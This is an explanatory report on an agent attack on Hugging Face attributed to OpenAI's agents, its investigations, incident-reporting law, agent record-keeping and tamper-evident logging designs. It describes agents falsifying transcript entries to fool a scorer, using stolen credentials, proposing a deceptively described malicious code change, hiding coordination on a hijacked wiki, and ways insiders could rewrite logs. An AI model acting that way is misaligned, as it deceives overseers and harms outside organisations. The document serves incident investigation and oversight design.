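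Falsified transcripts are the most serious problem with using such records as evidence. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, some recorded tool calls or results were not the real ones. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Their reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. But their automated search missed some cases they already knew about, and skilful falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. The investigators doubt that skilful falsification was widespread, because they would then expect to see attempts of intermediate skill as well.

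Hashes and signatures would not have exposed these entries, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their agent-monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access to it. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented reruns that could have tested why the agents acted as they did and how readily they would do it again. OpenAI kept the model, so someone could still run those tests later. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, which destroyed any evidence that nobody had copied first.

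The last weakness was in the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Kahn quotes Greenblatt describing the agents' work as "often missing key details, wrong".

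These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies by the analysis agents but were not confident that they would have caught them. They also point out that people could not have read this much material in the time available. Dai and colleagues found that the best AI examiner missed about half of all altered transcripts, which suggests that more time with the same tools would not have solved the problem.

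### OpenAI's report and METR's

OpenAI published its own report the same day, 26 August. It covers far more of the incident, from the first file agents wrote to Artifactory in April to the clean-up in late July. It includes the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the warnings staff received before the attack. It ends with a long table of events, most timed to the minute.

But it gives readers little they could use to check the account. The table rarely identifies the record behind an entry. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the actual messages that staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month. Hugging Face's account, published in July, included code and evidence from its systems.

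METR's report covers a shorter period in much more depth. It quotes the agents' reasoning and messages, explains how the investigators reached their figures, and states what they could not rule out.

Where both reports date the same event, they agree. OpenAI puts the agents' discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July and their first command on one of its servers at 16:07 the next day. Wijk and colleagues place the discovery on the same morning and the command on the same afternoon. This agreement gives some support to their reconstructed timing, but it doesn't independently confirm what happened, because both reports rely on data from OpenAI's systems and OpenAI drew on the METR investigation when it wrote its own report.

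Some of OpenAI's claims remain untested. OpenAI writes that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Checking that would require running the monitor on the original transcripts, and the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigators' remit. In a separate exercise, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Those findings are a good reason to ask for evidence of OpenAI's claim, though they do not disprove it.

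### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the inquiry could cover. These limits excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of the company's response. The investigators also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

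OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private version. It also removed the method for calculating how long resets lasted, so readers cannot recalculate the estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI redacted no other information important to the conclusions, except where noted.

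Kahn objects to the short visits, the narrow scope and the lack of access to the main model. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argues that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Common Dreams quotes two legal researchers, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, as saying that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

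Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. OpenAI invited them back twice, answered their questions and gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, which they consider a strong precedent. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

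OpenAI helped the investigators estimate that the first transcripts covered only about 30% of the attack, and let them publish the estimate even though it reflected badly on the data OpenAI had first selected. That counts in the investigators' favour. The limits on scope seem a bigger problem than the redactions. Readers have been told about the important redactions, but nobody outside OpenAI's control has published a check of its account of the weeks before the attack or of the events of 19 July.

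### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Lawyers disagree about whether the case had to be reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats it as showing the need for better rules on sharing information, but Bastians and Herbosch think the EU's AI Act already required a report.

The EU duty applies to models on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore matter a great deal legally, even though it powered only about 5% of the agents. OpenAI's report describes one GPT-5.6 agent running code on a Hugging Face server and others reading protected data. If the logs had not recorded which model each agent used, it would be hard even to begin to argue that the duty applies.

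Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation in the US to publish so much detail. California's rule on models that deceive their developers might apply, since agents falsified their own records, but it also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### Other incidents in 2026

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity from traces on a site that OpenAI did not run. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, though its leadership had known for weeks.

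OpenAI also filed an incident report with the European Commission, which confirmed receiving it but would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report without undue delay. The legal basis for the report is unclear. Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so the episode does not obviously meet any of the thresholds in the EU's code of practice. As with Hugging Face, it may also matter whether the agents used a released model.

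The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its own incident report on unsanctioned actions by agents during cybersecurity tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it as a sign that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. According to Kahn, the institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos model when one of the most serious incidents of the summer occurred. In such a case, the tester may hold the best logs, but the EU requires the company that made the model to report the incident. That company can report only what the tester tells it or what its own copies of the logs contain.

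Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which its Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. In response, it temporarily paused high-risk evaluations and some training, strengthened its sandboxes and imposed stricter requirements on outside evaluators. One of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers OpenAI's or Anthropic's incidents, so it is unclear whether the Act required a report.

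### The Commission's questions

By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny, relaying Euronews, reports that the AI Office had judged the companies' earlier voluntary submissions insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

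The companies can answer the Commission's later question about the number of incidents only if they have searched their records for incidents they did not notice at the time. OpenAI's staff missed the significance of the Artifactory message board in June, and outside researchers found the wiki.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, and The Next Web notes that it can also fine them for supplying incomplete information. A gap in a company's logs could therefore become a legal problem in itself if the company presents its answer as complete.

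## Which records of an agent should be kept and handed over

In the Hugging Face case, investigators had to rely on whatever OpenAI's systems had saved and estimate times that a harness could have recorded automatically. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose what companies should record before an incident occurs, and all of them include tool calls. The papers differ on how far to rely on an agent's reasoning text, and they only partly specify which records a report must contain.

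### Working back from causes to records

Ezell and colleagues start with the three types of cause they found in EchoLeak (system, contextual and cognitive), then identify the records that could reveal each one. They divide cognitive errors into four kinds: an agent can fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly.

Their example is a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, or misunderstand what a subscription is and leave out automatic billing. It might also build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available, or forget to handle errors as it writes the code.

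Each type of cause needs different evidence. System prompts and change logs help identify system factors. User prompts, the web pages an agent read and details of its tools help identify contextual factors. Reasoning text, actions and timestamps can help identify all three types of cause, so they are the most useful records if a company can keep only a few.

Even a complete transcript is missing some information. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the state of a tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and a note of how the agent gained access. If an agent works in a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which won't show whether the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

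They add tool versions and non-sensitive settings, such as the random seed, to the redacted logs and system details that belong in a report. The company should keep the full logs, training details, and records of harness changes for investigators.

### Records that matter more for agents

Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements for incidents in which someone compromises an agent's security. Their main additions to the earlier framework are what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated the task to whom, and how multiple agents communicated.

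For several elements, a company would keep one record of what the design allowed and another of what happened. It would record the tools available to the agent and the calls it made, with their arguments and responses, as well as the planned arrangement of agents and the agents that ran. The two records can differ greatly. Research on Android apps found that they often request more permissions than they use, so a list of permissions is a poor guide to what an app did. But an investigator still needs that list to judge what else could have gone wrong.

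The paper treats autonomy the same way. A company may design a coding agent so that a person must approve each change, but the agent's autonomy in practice depends on how people use that control. The paper does not specify how to document this. Approval times would be one easily collected clue, since a person who approves fifty changes in a minute has probably not read them.

Memory here means notes or files that an agent keeps between runs. According to the paper, a version number is enough for a fixed outside source. If the agent can edit the source, or the source has no versions, the company should save a full copy. The paper also recommends saving the full text the model received, because an attacker's instructions may exist only while the agent is running.

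Two of the elements in the table are harder to apply than they look. The table includes the authentication tokens an agent used, but anyone who stole a log containing working tokens could use them, and an identifier for each token would usually be enough. Logs of interactions with the operating system can be too detailed to interpret. For example, a log may record the screen position of a click when the investigator needs to know that the agent clicked "approve".

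### Who can reach each record

A good list of records is of limited use if the investigator can't get them, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by access. White-box access covers the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers the deployer's logs, prompts and document stores, and black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. These categories are rough, and an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt, for example.

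One proposal ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears, in nine steps from the working memory of the AI chips down to the training data. The table below combines that ranking with the record types in the other proposals.

| Record | Who writes or holds it | Question it helps answer | How soon it vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text the model received | Harness; sometimes the model provider | Which instructions and information preceded the action | With the request, unless someone logs it |
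| Reasoning text | Model provider; the deployer may get only a summary | Why the agent may have acted | With the request, or when the provider deletes its copy |
| Tool calls and results | Harness; outside services may have their own record | What the agent did | When the log's retention period ends |
| Memory reads and writes | Harness or memory store | Whether an earlier run influenced this one | When the log expires or the agent overwrites the entry |
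| Approvals, permission checks and accounts used | Deployer's sign-in and authorisation systems | Who allowed the action | When those systems' logs expire |
| Messages between agents | Software that coordinates the agents | Which agent started the task or passed it on | At once, unless that software saves them |
| Document stores the agent searches | Deployer | Whether planted or outdated material misled the agent | At the next edit, unless someone has a copy |
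| Versions, settings and available tools | Deployer for the harness; provider for the model | Which system ran | At the next update, unless someone keeps a history |
| Weights and training data | Model provider | Whether training contributed | Slowly, but outsiders rarely have access |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the shortest-lived evidence survives only if someone had already set up logging. They also note that the most durable evidence is often the most informative about causes such as poisoned training data, but it usually stays with the provider. A law would therefore need two duties, one to record short-lived evidence as the agent runs and another to give investigators access to the durable evidence.

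### Linking an action to an agent and a person

When an agent acts through an employee's account, other systems record the employee's name. This is one reason nobody could tell whether the agent or a person had sent the fourth message in Zhao's email case. Pustozerova and colleagues would record the identity behind every tool call, whether the agent was using a person's permissions or its own, and the delegation chain from whoever set the task through each agent that passed it on.

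An agent's name may not identify which copy was involved, since a company can run hundreds at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends linking each role to one run, its configuration, its permissions and the run that started it. When several agents work together across companies, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the records consistent.

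Common standards offer little help so far. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose *HANSARD*, a design for investigating systems of many agents. They note that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to a person. MCP, a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in audit function. A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, provides only an identifier for matching related messages.

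*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, also lists more reliable attribution among its seven recommendations. The Hugging Face breach illustrates the need, since OpenAI took days to recognise that the agents involved were its own.

Attribution becomes harder when many agents contribute to the same harm. Sardianos and colleagues describe "attribution laundering", in which interchangeable agents share out a harmful act so that removing any one of them would not have prevented it. They propose a measure based on rerunning the incident with some agents removed. Let v be the fall in the probability of harm when the investigator removes a given set of agents. The measure is then:

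ρ = (v for all agents together − the sum of v for each agent alone) ÷ v for all agents together

Suppose any one of three agents could have leaked a file. Removing one agent changes nothing, so each has a v of 0. Removing all three prevents the leak, so the group has a v of 1. This gives ρ = 1, which means the harm came from the group. If the three agents formed a chain in which every step was necessary, each would have a v of 1 and ρ would be (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2. The measure is untested. A company that runs spare agents for reliability could get a high value without doing anything wrong.

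The same paper says that, before naming a responsible party, an investigator should have a complete, protected record, reruns that support the causal claim, and confirmation from another organisation's independent records. If applied literally, this standard might have prevented anyone from naming OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because the main model was unavailable for reruns. That seems too strict, since matching records from two companies can establish whose agents acted even if nobody can yet explain why they did so.

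### Disagreements over what to require

The biggest disagreement is over reasoning text. The Singapore document recommends that developers log it in detail, including plans the agent rejected. Ezell and colleagues consider it useful but fallible. Sardianos and colleagues would keep it but never rely on it alone to support a causal claim. This last position is the safest for a regulator's findings, and investigators could still use reasoning text to decide where to look.

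The lists also differ in detail. HANSARD records every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and delegation. It does not record memory reads separately, although a record of what the model received should normally include them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* adds permission checks, access to credentials, newly installed add-ons and rejected requests. Rejected requests are easy to overlook, as the missing exchanges in SWE-agent's transcripts showed.

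How finely to divide the record matters too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes eight fields for each step, including who acted, the tool's request and response, and the result of any check. It warns that a single entry covering a plan, three tool calls, an edit and a test is too coarse to show which part failed. It also separates observations, such as an error code, from interpretations, such as the model's statement that the code means a file is missing.

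Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which of their elements should be mandatory and how much of the activity before and after an incident a company should log. They worry that too much paperwork could cause failures. GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which data the developers of the most advanced models must preserve. In the US, the security and standards agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary incident practices in October 2026, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

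A duty to preserve records should not depend on whether an incident turns out to be reportable. GovAI notes that California officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, yet its records were valuable.

Zhao's more basic criticism is that existing guidance lists what a system should record without identifying which records would settle a particular claim. For example, settling the claim "The agent sent no unapproved attachments" requires records from both the approval server and the mail gateway, however detailed the agent's own log is. A sensible minimum would cover the model's full input, tool calls with results, memory changes with their sources, the identity behind each action, and the versions in use. All of these records can disappear early, and few can be reconstructed afterwards.

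The evidence for any such list is still expert judgement. Two editors wrote the Pustozerova paper from the experts' input, and the experts did not necessarily endorse every part. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from other safety fields, and their EchoLeak analysis relied on public information. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold, "not a validated standard". HANSARD is a design that nobody has built. A useful trial would give investigators different sets of records from the same staged incidents and compare how often they found the cause with each set.

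### A memory attack that outlasts the logs

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may expire before anyone notices an attack that builds gradually. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order medicines and lets it keep notes between runs. On 12 January, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and saves a note that one product code has replaced another. On 9 February, a second page leads it to note that such replacements need no pharmacist's approval. On 1 September, it orders the wrong strength of a drug and a patient is harmed. The hospital finds the notes on 15 September, but its logs go back only to 15 March, so it has no logs of the agent reading either page.

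The hospital still has the order, the September transcript and the notes, which show how the wrong drug arrived. It no longer has the web pages or the records of the runs in which the agent saved the notes. Without them, an attack, a careless instruction from an employee and a bad summary by the agent would be hard to tell apart, and each needs a different fix.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that companies extend if an incident needs investigation, but in this case the extension would come too late. They also suggest longer storage from the outset in riskier settings, which would work if the hospital had put medicine orders in that category. Copying the agent's memory on discovery, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise for evidence that can change, would preserve the notes but not a record of where they came from.

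Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short compared with how long intruders can go unnoticed and how long lawsuits take. They would keep hashes for years and delete the content sooner. An old hash can't restore deleted text, but if the hospital later found an exact copy of the web page in a backup, the hash could confirm that the agent had read it.

A better fix for this attack would be to store each note with its source, its date and the run that created it, and to start the retention period when someone deletes the note. The memory software should fill in these details, because a compromised agent could falsify them. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that existing memory systems may not support this kind of tracing.

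Shorter retention periods can fail even without a gradual attack. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI says it discovered the break-in 54 days later, on 11 August (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). Under a 30-day limit, logs from the day of the break-in would have been deleted more than three weeks before the discovery. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government site during tests in May and August. Anthropic disclosed this in October.

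### How much storage the records need

Longer retention would require more storage, but the amount depends heavily on how the agent framework saves its data. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui et al., 2026) tested eight frameworks with the same model and tools. In the main test, agents answered questions about ten documents that totalled 600 KB. One framework kept nothing and another kept too little to reconstruct the run. The other six kept enough to rebuild the conversation history, and the average size of their records ranged from 0.33 MB to 5.10 MB per task.

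Much of the difference came from repetition, because some frameworks save the entire history again at every step. In one test, an agent read a 2 KB file 200 times and generated 323 MB of data. When the researchers stored each repeated block only once, the records from the main test became 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and every restoration check still passed.

At 10,000 tasks a day, the largest default would produce 51 GB of records a day, or about 9.3 TB in six months. A smaller form that keeps the same conversation history would need about 0.6 TB for the same period. Real use can produce more data. In a working system that prepared supply-chain quotes, the median task produced 715 KB, but one task in ten produced more than 81 MB.

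A history that can be reconstructed may still lack important evidence. Only two of the six frameworks saved the system prompt with the history. The other four kept any system prompt in the program's code, so a company using one of them would need to preserve that code as well.

A second record from outside the harness need not take up much more storage. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the outside observations took up 8% as much space as the harness's own record. But their actual setup used 2.78 times the space of the original record, mainly because it copied the whole file each time a harness rewrote it. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) measured a different kind of audit record at 1,876 bytes per run, alongside a trace of 11,243 bytes.

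For text-based agents, then, disk space is a weak reason to delete logs after a few weeks. Sensitive content is a stronger reason, because the longer logs are kept, the more time someone has to steal them. Storing repeated material only once also complicates deletion, because a block that contains one customer's data may belong to several runs. Yu and colleagues did not solve that problem. Agents that work from screenshots or video could need far more space than these tests suggest.

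## Signed and chained logs

Keeping logs for longer also gives a company more time to edit them. If the log is an ordinary file, a regulator who receives it months after an incident cannot tell whether anyone has changed it. Cryptographers developed ways to detect such changes in the 1990s, and several papers from 2026 apply their methods to AI agents. The methods add little overhead and are well understood. Their main weakness is that the company under investigation usually runs the log and holds the signing key.

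### Building the chain

Before hashing an entry, the logging program has to write it as an exact sequence of bytes. Two programs can save the same tool call with its fields in a different order, or write the same amount as 500 and 500.0. The hashes then differ even though the meaning is the same, so an unaltered log could fail its check. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, avoids this by requiring a published set of rules that gives each record only one valid form. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format with the same property.

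The program then hashes each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

H is the hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes, and || means joining the two pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting value. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash depends on every entry so far.

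The program then signs every entry or, to save time, only the latest hash, which covers everything before it. Finally, it sends that hash and the number of entries to another party. This deposit is a checkpoint, and papers often call sending it "anchoring".

Suppose an agent pays a supplier €5,000 instead of €500. Its log has three entries, shown here with invented four-character hashes (a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters).

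| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:01, agent reads invoice 881 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:00:04, agent requests payment of €5,000 | b204 |
| 3 | 10:00:05, bank confirms payment | e95a |

The program signs e95a and deposits it with an outside party. An employee later changes the amount in entry 2 to €500. Which check exposes the edit depends on how much else the employee changes.

| What the employee changes | Check that fails |
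|---|---|
| Entry 2 only | Recomputing the hash of entry 2 gives 41d7, but the log has b204 |
| Entry 2 and its hash | Recomputing the hash of entry 3 from 41d7 gives 0fa3, but the log has e95a |
| Entry 2 and both later hashes, without the signing key | The signature is for e95a, but the log now ends in 0fa3 |
| Entry 2 and both later hashes, with a new signature | The checkpoint is e95a, but the log now ends in 0fa3 |

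An employee with the key can therefore produce a false log that passes every internal check, and only the party that holds e95a can expose it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents in biology, reports that its own log has this limit. The chain catches accidental damage and edits by people without special access, but an administrator who controls both the log and the program that verifies it can rewrite the chain from any point. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, has the same limit.

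Cutting off the end of a log is even easier than editing it. If the employee deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the log looks as if it stopped earlier. A checkpoint should therefore include the number of entries.

Zhao's email case has the same problem. The agent's signed, chained log passed verification, but nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint, so Zhao could not rule out that someone had rebuilt the chain.

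A failed check is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it may appear. Sharif lists crashes, storage faults and deliberate tampering as causes of a broken chain, but the format's verification rules label every mismatch as tampering. A regulator would do better to require the company to explain any break.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

Logs can hold a lot of personal data, so designers need a way to delete it without breaking the chain. They chain a hash of the sensitive content and store the content itself elsewhere. In *aiAuthZ*, the program can erase the content after the retention period and the chain still verifies. The program also logs the erasure as a new event.

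Sharif's format likewise keeps only hashes of what the agent received and produced. When the company has to delete a whole record, it leaves a marker containing the original record's hash, so that a checker can accept the break in the chain. The marker records the deletion and the stated reason, but a company could use privacy law as an excuse to remove an inconvenient entry.

Because the content is stored separately from the hashes, if the company loses the content, investigators may be able to verify the chain but learn little from it about what the agent did. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this among the limits of their design. A duty to keep a tamper-evident log would therefore need to cover the content as well as the hashes.

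### Merkle trees and short proofs

Checking only part of a simple chain is awkward. To prove that an early entry belongs to a million-entry log, a company has to supply material for every later entry so that the checker can recompute the final hash.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The program hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, is left. The root depends on every entry, just as the last hash in a chain does.

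A regulator who holds the root of an eight-entry log can check entry 3 with an inclusion proof. The company supplies entry 3 and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The regulator hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final value with the root. If entry 3 differs from the original, the values will not match.

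Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built such a log for agents on personal computers and measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for 10,000 entries. Producing a proof took about 19 milliseconds, mostly because the program first loaded every hash in the tree, which a better implementation could avoid.

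A consistency proof shows whether today's log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Suppose the regulator kept the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The company supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The regulator hashes the old root with this value and checks that the result equals the new root. If the company has changed entry 2 since then, it can't find a value that passes this check. Logs of other sizes may need a few more hashes, but these proofs also stay short.

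### From research logs to Certificate Transparency

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree of this kind so that nobody has to trust the log's operator. Auditors challenge the operator to prove that particular events are still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions. In their presentation, Crosby and Wallach report speeds of more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second. They also stress auditing, since a log that could expose tampering doesn't deter it if no one asks for a proof.

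The best-known use of the idea is Certificate Transparency. Websites prove their identity with certificates from companies called certification authorities, and a careless or hacked authority can give an impostor a valid certificate for someone else's site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of these certificates that anyone can check for suspicious ones. Nordberg (2014) points out in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that the system uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach described them.

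The logs can be checked too. Under a late draft of the same document, the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone with a signed timestamp from a log can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one, that is evidence against its operator.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log and show a different one to each auditor, with valid proofs for both. Certificate Transparency identified this "split view" problem but left the solution to later work (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026). *NovaFabric*, the system for recording agent runs presented in the same paper, uses a later remedy in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone relies on it, so the operator has to deceive the witnesses as well.

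Certificate Transparency shows that Merkle logs work at internet scale. Its designers intended browsers to refuse unlogged certificates, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to use a log. Agent logs lack this advantage because mail servers and banks don't generally refuse unlogged requests from agents.

### When someone steals the key

Many signing keys stay the same for months, so a thief who copies one can forge old log entries as easily as new ones. Forward integrity limits this damage. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) develops the theory and includes audit logs as one of its uses.

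The logging program starts from a secret key, K_0, and uses a new key for each entry:

K_i = H(K_(i−1))

The logging system uses the key K_i to compute an authentication code for entry i, which nobody can produce without that key. It then derives the next key and erases K_i.

An attacker who takes over the machine just after entry 600 gets K_601 and can forge entry 601 and everything after it. Forging entry 600 would require K_600, and getting that from K_601 would mean running the hash function backwards, which is not feasible. With a single unchanging key, the attacker could have forged all 600 earlier entries too.

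*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and stops an attacker who takes over a logging machine from reading earlier entries or changing them without detection. This would be useful if an agent broke into the machine that logged it, because it could not secretly rewrite the record of how it got in. It could still delete entries from the end, so an outside party needs to know how many there were.

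To verify an entry, a checker starts from K_0 and derives every key up to the one for that entry. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) criticises the amount of computation this takes, which grows with the length of the log. The computation matters on small sensors, but an ordinary computer can derive a million keys in about a second.

Forward integrity offers much less protection against the log's owner. A company that secretly kept a copy of K_0 could derive all the later keys and rewrite the log from the beginning, and it is very hard to prove that no copy exists. A regulator worried about the company rather than an intruder still needs checkpoints.

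Checkpoints also help when someone steals an ordinary signing key. A thief who takes the key on 10 March can sign a false entry and date it 3 March. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes relying on the time an outside log received the entry instead of the date written in it. The outside log would show that the false entry arrived on or after 10 March, so a checker could reject it.

### Designs for AI agents

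When *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed agent systems in April, only two of the approaches it covered had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The paper grades protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale has no level for outside checkpoints, without which a company could rebuild and re-sign its own log.

Several more designs have appeared in 2026.

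| Design | What it signs | Where checkpoints go | Measured performance | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | The blockchain transaction for each batch | Public blockchain | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Editing, deletion, reordering, forked logs |
| *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* | Event records, as a suggested control | Blockchain or another outside service | None | None |
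| *Agent Audit Trail* | Each record, optionally | A separate append-only store, as a recommendation | None reported | None reported |
| *NovaFabric* | Batches of events, then the whole run | Merkle log with outside witnesses, plus a trusted timestamp | At most 61.6 requests a second in a test with 314 machines | Three kinds of tampering |
| *Right to History* | The root of the tree | Nowhere yet | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action | Direct edit of a stored entry, among others |

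Bindschaedler and colleagues published the most detailed tests. Their recorder chains the events, groups each batch of 100 into a Merkle tree, and posts the tree's root to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can easily rewrite it. Each root incorporates the one before, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

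Signing and chaining added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper describes the addition as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but that includes the roughly 20 microseconds and 272 bytes that a plain log took in the same test. Either delay is tiny compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a model to reply. Closing a batch took longer, up to 30 milliseconds for roughly one event in 100, but a production system could do that work in the background.

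The researchers tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 artificial events. A hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both attacks on the final event because there was no later event to reveal the change. Adding Merkle trees exposed these too. Neither method detected a fork, in which someone writes a second, internally valid version of the log, but comparing the log with the roots on the blockchain exposed all ten forks.

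These results confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts, but they are only a modest test of security. The bare chain caught nine edits out of ten, but it could not have done so if the simulated attacker had recomputed the later hashes, as a competent insider would. The fork test comes closest to simulating such an insider, and only the outside checkpoints passed it. The researchers also ran the recorder on real agent transcripts, but only to measure its speed, and the transcripts contained just 38 events.

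*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) presents an architecture but doesn't test its performance or security. The architecture would send a checkpoint immediately for high-impact events, such as human approvals and data transfers, and group routine events into batches. Brömme warns that the order of entries on a blockchain can reflect network delays and fees, so if the order of events matters, a separate component has to number them first.

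Brömme cites the Hugging Face attack as the motivation for this design. Checkpoints might have shown whether agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. If an outside party had received hourly hashes of the files in Artifactory, investigators could have checked the copy against them. Checkpoints would not have exposed the falsified transcript entries.

Sharif's proposal is the closest to a common format. It requires 11 fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. Each session ends with a record containing a hash of the session up to that point, which the company should store in a separate system. Signatures are optional and are made with the agent's own key.

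The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF, which develops many internet standards. Sharif submitted this version as an individual in March 2026, and it was due to expire on 29 September. No IETF working group had adopted it. The draft is not a standard, despite its subtitle, *A Standard Logging Format for Autonomous AI Systems*, and a company that follows it can't claim the IETF's approval.

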